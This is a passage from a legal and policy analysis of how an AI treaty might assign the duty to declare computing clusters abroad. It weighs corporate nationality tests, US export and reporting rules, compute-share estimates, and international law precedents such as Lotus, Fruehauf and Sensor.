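Drafters can define it differently. In *Diallo*, the ICJ recalled an earlier case in which the United States could bring a claim for two American companies that owned all of an Italian one, because a treaty between the two countries gave those companies rights of their own. *Joint dissenting opinion of Judges Al-Khasawneh and Yusuf*, from a later stage of *Diallo*, argues more broadly that investment treaties had led to a "wholesale abandonment" of the distinction between a company and its shareholders.

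Looking behind a company for security reasons also has old precedents. The ICJ observed in 1970 that domestic courts look behind companies to stop fraud or the evasion of legal obligations. During the two world wars, governments did so to seize enemy property, even when the company holding it was incorporated in their own country.

### An ownership test in US export law

The United States has written a detailed ownership test, though it was not in force in early December 2026. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports, keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and other bodies that it considers a security risk. Exporters need a license to send them certain goods.

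BIS used to apply a "legally distinct" standard. If a company was on the list, its branches in the same country were covered too, but a subsidiary was not unless BIS listed it separately. This is the same distinction as in the Abu Dhabi example. BIS explained in the Federal Register (2025) that the standard let listed companies evade the restrictions by creating new foreign companies, and that it had to keep publishing new rules to add them.

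Its solution, the Affiliates Rule, extends the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed entities together own at least 50%, directly or indirectly. In BIS's example, listed Company A owns 35% of Company C and listed Company B owns 15%. Their stakes total 50%, so the restrictions cover C. If C owns half of Company D, the restrictions also cover D, although A and B's combined economic stake in D is only 25%.

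If an exporter cannot work out who owns its customer, it has to resolve the doubt, get a license or find an exception that applies. A significant minority stake or a shared board member is a warning sign that calls for more checks. An AI treaty could similarly put the burden of proof on the operator. If an operator would not disclose its owners, every state with a plausible link to it could be required to report the cluster until the operator disclosed them.

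The Affiliates Rule took effect on September 29, 2025 and was in force for about six weeks. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended it from November 10, 2025 and scheduled it to return automatically on November 10, 2026. Days before that date, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension through January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) linked the extension to the US-China trade truce.

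The US Treasury has long used the same 50% threshold for sanctions, so many companies and banks already know how to trace ownership, and the suspension is not evidence that the test is unworkable. However, a test that reaches many Chinese subsidiaries can become a bargaining chip, as it did in this case. A single government would find it harder to suspend a definition of nationality set by treaty.

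The test would also need some adapting, because BIS only has to decide whether its restrictions cover a company, whereas a treaty's drafters need a rule that identifies its home state. They could add up the stakes by nationality, but a company with three owners from different countries holding 40%, 35% and 25% would have no home state, and one split 50–50 between two countries would have two. Raising the threshold to "more than 50%" would leave the evenly split company with no home state instead of two.

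### The Abu Dhabi example under each test

The table below applies the four tests to both variants of the Abu Dhabi example and to two other cases. In the joint venture, an American and an Emirati company each own half of an operator that they incorporated in the UAE and manage from Abu Dhabi. In the Malaysian case, a Chinese company runs a cluster in Malaysia through a wholly owned subsidiary incorporated and managed in Singapore. For simplicity, the ownership test stops at the top company in each group and excludes that company's own shareholders.

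| Test | UAE subsidiary of US parent | Branch of US parent | 50–50 joint venture in UAE | Chinese-owned operator in Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of incorporation | UAE | United States | UAE | Singapore |
| Headquarters | UAE or United States, depending on where its managers decide | United States | UAE | Singapore |
| Ultimate parent | United States | United States | No single parent | China |
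| At least 50% ownership | United States | United States | United States and UAE | China |

The branch is American under every test. For a subsidiary, an incorporation test gives the same result as a territorial rule, and the nationality rule loses its main advantage, the American records. If drafters want the home state to add something, they need a test based on the parent company.

The parent test is hard to apply to joint ventures. Large AI projects can have partners from several countries. OpenAI names G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as its partners in Stargate UAE, a mix of Emirati, American and Japanese companies. Most of them do not run the chips, so they would not count under a rule based on the operator. But if several partners formed a joint company to run a cluster, the treaty would need a tiebreaker. A reasonable one would be the location of the joint company's headquarters,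 which in the example would make the UAE the home state.

In the Malaysian case, the incorporation test would oddly require Singapore to declare a cluster that stands in Malaysia and belongs to a Chinese group. Singapore could question the subsidiary's managers, but it could not inspect the site or demand the parent's records in China. The parent test correctly leads to China, as long as it goes by the location of the parent's headquarters. Alibaba's listed parent company, for example, is managed from Hangzhou but incorporated in the Cayman Islands. If the treaty used the parent's place of incorporation, Alibaba's clusters around the world would have the nationality of the Cayman Islands, a British territory.

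US regulators already use wording that avoids this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19 covers customers that are headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent is. It also adds a license requirement for advanced chips going to Malaysia, but exempts qualifying recipients with an American ultimate parent.

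The ultimate parent's headquarters therefore seems to be the best of these tests for a treaty, with the joint venture's own headquarters as a fallback. The parent's headquarters is fairly easy to check and expensive to manipulate. Unlike a test based on territory, however, this test can shift the duty to declare a cluster to another state even if the cluster stays where it is. If an Emirati fund bought the American parent and moved its headquarters to Abu Dhabi, the duty to declare all of the parent's clusters, on every continent, would pass from the United States to the UAE.

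### How much computing the United States could declare

Richardson and colleagues have made the most direct attempt to measure how far a nationality claim would reach. They searched for data center projects in 193 countries, leaving out the United States, and found 775 projects in 123 of them. They stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024. For each country, they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, a standard question about "sovereign compute projects", then followed up the results and checked the sources by hand. They recorded each project's operator and details such as its funding, purpose and delays.

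American companies operated only 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of total investment value. Among projects with reported AI uses, they operated 27% of projects, which accounted for 56% of the value. Chinese companies operated 8% of all projects, representing 5% of the value. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (2025), an earlier version of the paper with appendices, shows that most of the Chinese value was in China and only 1% of the total was abroad.

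Richardson and colleagues say that foreign companies operated about 53% of the investment value. But this figure combines the American share with all of the Chinese share, which includes Chinese companies' projects in China. Without those domestic projects, the foreign share is about 49%, nearly all of it operated by American companies.

They then estimated how much of the world's computing capacity the United States could claim authority over. The market research firm Synergy Research Group puts 54% of capacity in the United States, which leaves 46% abroad. If American companies operate 48% of the capacity abroad, the total is:

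0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 = 0.76, or 76%.

Using the 56% figure for AI projects gives 80%. United States territory accounts for most of the total in both calculations. The nationality claim adds 22 percentage points in the first and 26 in the second.

The biggest gap in the data is the 36% of investment value with no identified operator. The 76% estimate treats all of it as non-American, which is probably too cautious. Where the operator is known, American companies have 75% of the value (48 of 64 percentage points). If they had the same share of the unidentified part, the United States could claim about 88% of world capacity. If they ran all of the unidentified part, the figure would be 93%.

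These figures could also be too high, because public information about Chinese data centers is scarce. Uncounted Chinese capacity would lower both the American share of the world total and the American share of capacity abroad. The sample is also not random. A search for "sovereign" projects may find a larger share of the projects that governments publicize than of those that companies build for themselves with little publicity.

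Investment is also a rough measure of computing capacity. Wages and import costs differ between countries, large buyers get discounts, and a dollar buys very different equipment when spent on AI chips rather than file storage. Many projects had no published value. The $360 billion in the dataset includes planned projects, some of which may never open. About 12% of all projects, and 30% of those in Malaysia, had reported setbacks.

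These problems affect only the part of the estimate that covers sites outside the United States, so they have a limited effect on the total. If a dollar bought one-third less computing at American-run sites abroad than at other sites there, the American share abroad would fall from 48% to 38%, and the American share worldwide from 76% to about 72%. If one counted projects regardless of size, using the 18% figure, the worldwide share would still be 62%.

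The 54% could be a bigger problem. The title of Synergy's publication refers to hyperscale data centers, the very large sites that cloud and internet companies run. The figure may leave out a government supercomputer or a midsize company's cluster, and it includes ordinary cloud servers. Reading 76% as the American share of the world's H100-equivalents would therefore be unwise.

Two definitions also matter for a treaty. Richardson and colleagues classify companies by headquarters. If the treaty used place of incorporation, the many foreign sites that belong to local subsidiaries of American cloud companies would drop out of the total, which could fall much closer to 54%. Richardson and colleagues also count a company as an operator if it runs a data center or provides cloud services there. Their list includes Equinix, which mainly rents space to customers who bring their own machines. If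 the treaty defined the operator as whoever runs the chips, some of Equinix's sites may have a different home state.

The United States could claim a 76% share by combining territory and nationality. Under a nationality rule alone, it would not declare clusters that foreign companies run on American soil. The dataset leaves out the United States, so it cannot be used to estimate how much this would lower the share. It also ends before the May 2025 announcements of Stargate UAE and Humain, which would probably raise the American share abroad.

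The researchers could assign every project to a host country, but they found no operator for 53% of projects. Some of these were only plans and may not have had an operator yet. Under a territorial rule, an outsider who spots a large data center in Malaysia immediately knows that Malaysia should have declared it. Missing declarations would be harder to notice under a nationality rule, because the outsider would first have to find out who runs the data center.

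### Why host states may object

Many governments support data centers at home because they want to depend less on other countries' laws. Richardson and colleagues mention India's data center policy and the European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan, both of which present domestic data centers as a matter of national or European interest. In 26 countries, American companies accounted for all the investment value that the researchers could link to American or Chinese operators, and in eight countries Chinese companies did. A government that had subsidized a "sovereign" data center might object to the United States or China reporting it to an international body.

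The seriousness of this objection depends on what the home state reports. Much of what a declaration contains may already be in a press release. Exact coordinates are more sensitive, especially for a host under missile attack. The size of clusters that serve the host's own ministries or armed forces is also sensitive, because it would reveal something about the host government's capabilities.

A legal claim also doesn't guarantee control. Richardson and colleagues note that control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements. They expect the United States would have to negotiate its claims with host countries.

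Hosts have some leverage in such negotiations. They could require foreign operators to incorporate locally, which would make the host the home state too under an incorporation test. In *Diallo*, the ICJ left open whether a shareholder's state may protect a company if the host had made local incorporation a condition of doing business. Requiring local incorporation would not work under a parent test, but a host could also insist that a local partner own 51% of the operator. The UAE might then formally be the home state even though the American company supplied the chips, the software and most of the engineers.

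The United States might also object to this rule. Although it would let the United States declare the clusters that American companies operate in the Gulf, it would make China responsible for declaring those that Chinese companies operate in Malaysia. American officials who worry about Chinese companies training models abroad would probably rather get those figures from Malaysia.

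## Reporting duties that follow a company abroad

A home state can declare a foreign cluster only if it can find out what is there. It can order its companies to report what they do in other countries (an extraterritorial reporting duty), or it can attach conditions to chip exports. The United States has tried both. The reporting order came closer to what a treaty would need, but it produced only one survey and a proposed rule. The export conditions are in force and give the US government much information about some countries, but perhaps very little about the UAE.

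### The cluster clause in Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development of AI, on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2(a)(ii) directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from any company, individual or other organization that acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster". The reports had to give the existence and location of each cluster and its total computing power. These details and the company's name make up nearly everything in a treaty declaration. The clause did not limit the duty to clusters in the United States.

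The legal authority came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand reports from companies to learn whether American industry can supply the national defense. BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, reasoned that makers of missiles, aircraft and cybersecurity software increasingly rely on AI, so the government had to know which US companies had the hardware to develop powerful models. In January 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models.

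BIS proposed a permanent version in September (Federal Register, 2024). A cluster had to meet two conditions to count. Its machines had to be linked "transitively" by data center networking faster than 300 gigabits per second, so that machines A and C count as linked if both connect to B. Its theoretical maximum speed also had to exceed 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

A company that acquired or developed such a cluster, or planned to within six months, would have had to notify BIS by email each quarter. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. A notification due on April 15 would have had to include plans up to October 15, so the US government could have learned about a cluster in Abu Dhabi before any chips arrived. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters, and that their combined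 paperwork would take 5,000 hours a year.

The proposal had a weakness as a source for a treaty register because its reporting rules were based on changes. "Acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster triggered reporting, and a company could stop filing after confirming for seven quarters in a row that it had nothing new to report. A cluster that ran for five years could therefore drop out of the reports after about two. The topics BIS had to ask about also mostly concerned AI models, such as how companies protected them and how safety tests had gone. BIS could add questions about a cluster's location and size, and the order was clearly written on the assumption that it would, but the proposal did not list any.

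### The Abu Dhabi cluster under the 2024 proposal

The duty fell on every "covered U.S. person". The proposal defined this as any of the following:

- a US citizen
- a lawful permanent resident of the United States
- an entity "organized under the laws of the United States" or of any jurisdiction within it, "including foreign branches"
- an individual located in the United States

This definition plainly covers the branch in the Abu Dhabi example, but it does not cover the subsidiary, because it mentions neither foreign subsidiaries nor ultimate parents. BIS had in effect chosen the incorporation test of nationality.

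The parent might still have had to report the subsidiary's cluster. It is itself a covered person, and it arguably acquired or developed the cluster if it bought the chips or if its engineers in California designed the network. A careful lawyer would probably have told it to file. But a company that wanted to avoid filing could have had the subsidiary sign the contracts and hire the engineers.

The definition also did not cover some clusters in the United States. If an Emirati company ran a cluster in Texas through an American subsidiary, the subsidiary would have to report it, but if the company used a branch, nobody would, because a branch of an Emirati company is not organized under American law. The US government could therefore have received reports on American companies' clusters in Abu Dhabi but not on an Emirati company's cluster in Texas.

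Stargate UAE would have raised a different problem, because G42 probably owns the chips there, while OpenAI and Oracle are to run them. The proposal covered companies that acquire, develop or possess a cluster. Adding "operate" to that list would have settled whether OpenAI and Oracle had to report. Without it, Oracle might have qualified, because "possession" can mean physical control without ownership, but OpenAI could have argued that it only uses machines that belong to someone else.

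Then there is the size of the cluster. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. For the Abu Dhabi example, that gives:

100,000 × 989 × 10^12 = 9.89 × 10^19 operations per second.

The cluster falls about 1% short of the threshold. An H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which some developers now use for much of their training, so the same cluster reaches nearly double the threshold in that format. BIS specified that one multiplication plus one addition counts as two operations, and that companies should ignore the higher speeds that chips reach by skipping zeros, but it did not specify the number format. The words "theoretical maximum" favor the faster format, so the branch would probably have had to report, though its lawyers could have argued otherwise.

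President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and there is no sign that BIS finalized the proposal. A later president could revive the reporting duty with a new order, as long as Congress keeps renewing the Defense Production Act.

### Duties that attach to the chip

Export controls also provide information about these clusters. A company applying for a license to ship AI chips has to tell BIS what it is sending, how many, to whom and for what purpose. Each application is a little like a declaration, except that it describes a shipment rather than a cluster.

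The duty also continues after the chip is delivered. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips, but the United States claims authority over the chips because they are made with American technology. If an Emirati company later sends some of them to Kenya, it needs whatever license American law requires for Kenya, even if nobody involved is American. The claim is based on the technology's origin rather than on territory or nationality, and other governments have often disputed such claims.

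Companies mostly comply with BIS requirements in practice because BIS can cut off their supply of new chips. The Defense Production Act is much harder to enforce. Willfully refusing to report under it carries a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison, and the fine alone would not deter a company that spends billions on a data center.

The duty attaches to the chip, but how strict it is depends on who receives the chip. Since November 2023, companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China have needed a license for advanced chips, even at their sites in other countries. BIS repeated this in its May 2026 *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. The rules became looser for trusted companies in October 2024, when a new program let approved data centers abroad receive chips without a separate license for each shipment. Export Compliance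 Daily (2024) reported that the host country also had to assure the US government that the technology would be "safe and secure", so the US government was already asking host states to vouch for clusters in their territory.

In January 2025, the Biden administration went further with the AI Diffusion Rule, formally BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which would have set license conditions for advanced chips worldwide. A company could apply for "universal" status if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in the United States or one of 18 allied countries, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* noted that exporters were due to comply with most of the changes from May 15, 2025.

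A universal company could build data centers in much of the world under a single authorization, with limits on how much it could build in each place. For instance, it could put no more than 7% of its AI computing power in any one country outside the allied group. Enforcing that limit would require knowing the company's total computing power and how much of it was in each country. If the rule had survived, the United States would probably have had a nearly complete worldwide list of clusters for each of its large cloud companies, including their subsidiaries. But in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026.

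### The rule of November 19, 2026

The text that rescinded it, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also created two new license requirements. (It calls AI "Super Intelligence", following a presidential order that changed the official term. This has nothing to do with the superintelligence that the MIRI draft would ban.)

One license requirement covers advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that they will be passed on illegally. Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt, "provided certain reporting requirements are met". An American company running a cluster in Malaysia can therefore report to BIS instead of getting a license.

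If the cluster in the Abu Dhabi example were in Malaysia instead, the exemption would apply to both the branch and the subsidiary, since both have an American ultimate parent. BIS would therefore get a report on the chips in either case, which the 2024 proposal would not have guaranteed.

But the duty to report falls on the exporter, reexporter or transferor, according to Morrison Foerster, and the company that runs the cluster is usually none of these. An exporter ships chips out of the United States, a reexporter ships them from one foreign country to another, and a transferor hands them to someone else within a country. If a Taiwanese manufacturer sends servers straight to an American cloud company's site in Malaysia, the manufacturer reports to the US government. The cloud company would report only if it shipped chips itself, for example from its own site in Singapore.

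The rule's summary does not list what the reports must contain. Whatever BIS asks for, a seller can report only what it knows, which is roughly the number and type of chips, the buyer and the delivery address. It has no way of knowing whether the buyer joined the chips into one cluster or several, or how many still work two years later. A treaty body that added up these reports would have a record of deliveries, but it would still need information from the operator to list the clusters.

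Even so, BIS should have a record of nearly every legal shipment of advanced American chips to these five countries, including Malaysia. Sellers to American groups have to report, and sellers to nearly everyone else have to apply for a license.

The other requirement concerns customers who use chips remotely. BIS concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not legally buy H100s could therefore rent the same chips in Malaysia. BIS (2026) presented the new rule as a way to stop companies from getting around its restrictions like this.

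An exporter now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides a "significant" volume of computing power to companies from Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A company counts as being from one of these places if its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. The rule applies to data centers anywhere in the world, whatever the operator's nationality. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that suggests products in an online store.

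The license requirement also applies if a data center takes on such a customer after the chips have arrived. The owner or operator may then have to get the license, and this is the only part of the rule that applies directly to the company running the machines. Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days from November 19 to get a license or "face future export restrictions". BIS adds that the government will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter export rules, so host states also have a reason to care about compliance.

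### What the US government still learns about the UAE

On July 10, 2026, the United States loosened its export controls so that the UAE government and approved companies can get advanced computing equipment without a license, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). The companies that no longer need a license for AI chips and servers include G42 and its subsidiary Core42, as well as Amazon, Apple, xAI and their subsidiaries in the UAE.

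The November rule restored older license requirements for several groups of countries, and BIS long listed the UAE in one of them. The July exemption presumably still holds, because an exemption matters only where companies would otherwise need a license. If so, an approved company can fill a data center in Abu Dhabi without filing the license applications that used to describe each shipment.

The US government still has other sources of information. Exporters normally file an electronic record when goods leave the United States, but these records don't cover servers that go straight from Taiwan to the Gulf. Companies that deal in controlled goods generally have to keep their records for five years and produce them if BIS asks. Nvidia is an American company, so the government can also ask it how many chips it has sold and to whom. If the reported limit of 500,000 advanced chips a year for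 the UAE is still in place, somebody presumably has to count the chips that go there.

Approval itself may come with reporting conditions, but press coverage of the July change did not make clear whether it does. This matters more than anything else on the list because regular reports from every approved company would let the United States declare American-run clusters in the Emirates immediately, without having to ask each company first.

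The rule on remote customers gives BIS little additional information. If an American company in Abu Dhabi rents a large amount of computing power to a Chinese firm, it may need a license, and BIS will learn of the arrangement. If the company serves only Emirati ministries and American start-ups, the rule does not require it to tell BIS anything, however large the cluster.

The US government may well receive more regular information about an American cluster in Malaysia than about an identical one in Abu Dhabi. This makes sense for export control, because the government trusts the approved companies in the UAE and worries about smuggling through Malaysia. A treaty register would need nearly the opposite, since the largest American-run clusters abroad are likely to be in the Gulf.

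### Three thresholds in one unit

The MIRI draft treaty measures computing in H100-equivalents, the 2024 proposal used operations per second, and the November rule uses total processing performance (TPP). BIS also uses TPP to rate single chips, as in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it performs per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. For an H100 this is 989 × 16 = 15,824. With 8-bit numbers the chip is twice as fast but each number is half as long, so TPP hardly changes. This avoids the problem that made it unclear which side of the 2024 threshold the Abu Dhabi cluster fell on.

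The November rule applies above 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H100-equivalents at 15,824 TPP each. The 2024 threshold of 10^20 operations per second is about 101,000 H100-equivalents at 16-bit precision and half that at 8-bit.

| Text | Threshold | H100-equivalents | What has to exceed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft treaty (2025) | 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | The cluster |
| November 2026 rule | 12,000,000 TPP | About 760 | Computing power provided to customers from China, Macau and other arms-embargoed countries |
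| 2024 proposed rule | 10^20 operations per second | About 101,000 (16-bit) or 50,500 (8-bit) | The cluster |

The November rule counts only the capacity that certain customers rent, so the figure of 760 is not a cluster size. A cluster of 100,000 H100s with only American and Emirati customers counts as zero, while a cluster of 1,000 H100s that a Chinese company rents in full counts as 15.8 million TPP, which is over the limit.

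The rule also adds together the computing power of linked data centers, meaning sites that share work and data as one system. For example, an operator that rents 500 H100s in Abu Dhabi to a Chinese company is providing 7.9 million TPP and needs no license. If it rents the same customer 300 more in a linked data center in Riyadh, the total rises to 12.7 million TPP and it needs a license. Morrison Foerster expects industry to comment on both the threshold and the method of adding, and BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, so both may change.

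The two thresholds that measure clusters differ by a factor of more than 6,000. The MIRI treaty's threshold is sixteen H100s, which fit in two standard servers. Many university laboratories have that many. The 2024 threshold would have covered only the largest sites in the world, such as the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, which should hold about 400,000 H100-equivalents if they have as many per megawatt as Epoch AI projects for the full gigawatt. A government that adopted the 2024 rule to comply with the treaty would receive no report of a foreign cluster of 40,000 H100s, which the treaty would require someone to declare.

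The network speed threshold for counting linked chips as one cluster also differs, at 25 gigabits per second in the MIRI draft treaty and 300 in the 2024 proposal. Two halls of 60,000 H100s each, joined at 100 gigabits per second, are one cluster of 120,000 under the draft treaty but would have been two clusters of 60,000 under the proposal. At 16-bit precision, the company would not have had to report either of the two smaller clusters.

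If 15 companies had shared the 5,000 hours a year that BIS estimated for reporting, each would have spent about 330 hours, which is trivial for a company like Microsoft. A threshold as low as 16 H100-equivalents would create a wider burden, because the United States would have to collect reports from thousands of companies, universities and hospitals, many of them without a legal department. The number would be smaller if the rule covered only clusters abroad, since few organizations of that size run machines in another country.

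### From American reports to treaty declarations

All of these reports go to one government, which cannot always pass them on. The Defense Production Act bars officials from disclosing confidential information collected under it unless the president determines that withholding it would harm the national defense. To send the 2024 reports to a treaty body, a president would have had to make that determination or persuade Congress to change the law. The UAE, as the host state, would not have seen the reports either, so it could not have compared them with its own count.

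The reports also serve American aims, which change quickly. Within about three years the United States ordered companies to report large clusters, revoked the order, issued and abandoned a worldwide licensing system, lifted license requirements for approved companies in the UAE and imposed new ones on Malaysia. A register based on these reports would have gained and lost whole countries in that time. A treaty would have to specify what a home state collects, regardless of changes in its export policy.

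American export rules can cover Amazon's Trainium chips as well as Nvidia's, because both are American, but they do not effectively reach Huawei's. BIS claims authority over some Huawei chips on the grounds that American tools or software probably went into making them, but a Chinese company that runs them in Malaysia is very unlikely to report them to Washington. As more countries buy Chinese chips, a count based on American export records will miss a growing share of the world's computing power, and most of the missing clusters will be those the United States already knows least about.

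A duty on the company avoids this problem because it applies whatever brand of chip the company uses. The 2024 proposal would need only a few changes to serve a treaty. It would have to add operating a cluster to the activities it covers, extend its definition to foreign subsidiaries, lower its threshold, require a quarterly report on every existing cluster, and allow the results to be sent to the treaty body. But it would still cover only American companies. China would have to impose a similar duty on its own companies, and other governments would need some way to check that it had.

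## When the host state's law or consent stands in the way

If the US government orders an American operator to report its cluster in Abu Dhabi and an Emirati law forbids the report, the company has to break one law or the other. If the company does report and American officials doubt what it says, they still need the UAE's consent to count the chips themselves. The classic judgment on what a state may order and do abroad is the Lotus case, which arose from a collision at sea.

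### The Lotus judgment

On August 2, 1926, the French mail steamer Lotus hit the Turkish coal ship Boz-Kourt on the high seas and cut it in two, killing eight Turkish nationals. After the Lotus reached Constantinople, Turkish police arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer who had been on watch, and a Turkish court sentenced him to 80 days in prison for manslaughter. France insisted that only French courts could try him. The two states took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the ICJ.

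France argued that Turkey had to name a rule of international law that allowed the prosecution. Turkey replied that it could prosecute unless a rule forbade it. The judges split evenly, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey in 1927.

The Court held that a state may not "exercise its power in any form" on another state's territory unless custom or a treaty allows it. But it found no general ban on a state applying its laws, in its own courts, to people and acts abroad, and said that states have "a wide measure of discretion" in doing so.

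*Dissenting Opinion by M. Loder* argued that no national law could bind anyone outside the state's territory. Most international lawyers today take a position in between and want a recognized link, such as territory or nationality. An American company that operates through a branch has that link with the United States. Even the strict territorial view that the Court set out for comparison made an exception for a state's own nationals. A foreign subsidiary is a harder case because it may have the host state's nationality.

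The Court said it would "undoubtedly" be illegal for a warship that happened to be near a collision to send an officer aboard the foreign ship to investigate or take evidence. The officer would not have to arrest anyone or use force. An American official who walked through a server room in Abu Dhabi, counting chips against a list of serial numbers without Emirati consent, would be doing much the same thing on land.

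The law is less clear if the official stays in Virginia and reads the serial numbers by logging in to the company's management system. Some lawyers would call this an exercise of power in the UAE, while others would say it happened only in Virginia. It is safer for the company's own staff to count the chips and send in the figures, though a few countries restrict even that. Switzerland, for instance, makes it a crime to perform official acts there for a foreign state without permission, and companies there sometimes worry that gathering evidence for a foreign authority counts as such an act.

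### Fruehauf and the trailers for China

In December 1964 Fruehauf-France, a French company, agreed to supply trailer equipment to Berliet, France's largest truck manufacturer. The Fruehauf Corporation of the United States owned two-thirds of the French company and controlled five of the eight seats on its board. Berliet was going to export the trailers to China, which was under an American embargo. According to Rizor's *Extraterritoriality of Export Controls* (1989), the US Treasury learned of the deal in January 1965 and ordered the American parent to stop it.

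This was how the Treasury usually worked, as Corcoran explains in *The Trading with the Enemy Act and the Controlled Canadian Corporation*. The embargo covered any foreign company that Americans owned or controlled, but officials threatened only the American owners, because US courts could easily reach them. They did this so quietly in Canada that leading politicians there seem not to have noticed for about seven years. A home state that collected cluster reports from parent companies could leave a host equally uninformed, which is a good reason for a treaty to give the host a copy of the reports.

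Berliet refused to cancel and threatened to sue. Berliet accounted for 40% of Fruehauf-France's exports, according to Quimbee's *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy*, and the damages could have exceeded five million francs. More than 600 employees would have lost their jobs if Fruehauf-France had collapsed. The French directors went to court, which put a temporary administrator in charge of the company for three months to deliver the trailers. The Paris appeal court upheld the decision in May 1965.

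Both courts relied on *abus de droit* (abuse of rights), a French doctrine that lets a court overturn a decision by the majority owners that goes against the company's own interest. Neither ruled on how far American law could reach. The judges concluded that the American side wanted to cancel the contract only to avoid personal liability under US law, which did not serve Fruehauf-France's interest. The Treasury then decided not to punish anyone, reasoning that the parent had not controlled the subsidiary while the administrator was running it.

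### Sensor and the Siberian pipeline

In the Sensor case, a Dutch court dealt directly with the reach of American law. After Poland's military government declared martial law in December 1981, President Ronald Reagan blamed the Soviet Union and restricted American exports of oil and gas equipment to it. In June 1982 he extended the restrictions to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and foreign companies that used American technology under license. The main target was a pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to Western Europe.

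Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company wholly owned by an American parent, had agreed to sell seismic equipment to a French buyer for use in the Soviet Union. It said the U.S. embargo prevented it from delivering. On September 17, 1982, the District Court in The Hague ordered it to deliver anyway.

The published report of the case, *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1992), lists three grounds on which the American order might have been lawful, and the court rejected all of them:

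- **Nationality.** Sensor was Dutch, because a 1956 treaty between the Netherlands and the United States gave a company the nationality of the state where it was formed.
- **The protective principle.** A state may punish foreigners for acts abroad that threaten its security, such as forging its currency, but the court did not think that an American foreign policy aim qualified.
- **Effects.** A state may sometimes regulate acts abroad that cause harm at home, but a Dutch company's exports to the Soviet Union had no direct and unlawful effect inside the United States.

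European governments also resisted the embargo outside the courts. Rizor recounts that Britain ordered four companies to ship their goods and that France requisitioned the equipment and delivered it. The Commerce Department retaliated by temporarily barring most of the European companies from receiving American exports, but Reagan lifted the June sanctions that November. An AI company might give in to such pressure sooner, because it depends on a steady supply of American chips.

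### What the cases imply for a subsidiary and a branch

The UAE subsidiary in the Abu Dhabi example closely resembles Sensor because its American parent owns all of it and, by the usual test, it has the host state's nationality. If the US government ordered the subsidiary itself to report, an Emirati court could reason as the Dutch court did and find that the order had no legal force in the UAE. An order to the parent would avoid this problem, at least for information the parent already has.

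The branch is less able to resist. It is an American company, so the nationality argument in *Sensor* would favor the United States. It also has no separate corporate interest for a court to protect from its owners, whereas the French judges in *Fruehauf* protected such an interest. Because the branch is on Emirati soil, the UAE could still forbid it to report, but the UAE would have to rely on its own secrecy laws.

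Both European companies would have lost a sale by obeying the United States, and their customers had a reason to sue. Reporting would cost a subsidiary much less than a lost sale, and refusing might cut off its access to new chips. A court that applied the French test could easily conclude that reporting was in the subsidiary's interest. The party most likely to object is a customer with a confidentiality clause, such as an Emirati ministry that rents computing time and wants to keep the amount secret.

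The Dutch court in *Sensor* used a treaty to determine the company's nationality. This suggests that if the UAE and the United States had both joined an AI treaty that based a company's nationality on its ultimate parent, a court in Abu Dhabi would have a treaty text that supported the American demand.

### Microsoft Ireland and the CLOUD Act

In 2013 American prosecutors in a drug case got a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails, which Microsoft stored in Dublin. The company refused to hand them over, arguing that an American warrant had no force in Ireland. The government replied that Microsoft could retrieve them from a desk in the United States. This is the same problem as the official in Virginia reading serial numbers, except that here the company would read the data.

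An appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016, and the Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018. Congress then changed the law. Jeong reports in *The Supreme Court fight over Microsoft’s foreign servers is over* that the Justice Department moved to drop the case on March 30, a week after the new law took effect, so the Court never ruled on it.

The CLOUD Act requires a provider to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. For a corporate group, the important word is "control". American courts generally ask whether a company has the legal right, and sometimes just the practical ability, to get the data. If a parent company in California can use a dashboard to see records of every chip its UAE subsidiary runs, it probably controls those records, so the choice between a subsidiary and a branch hardly matters.

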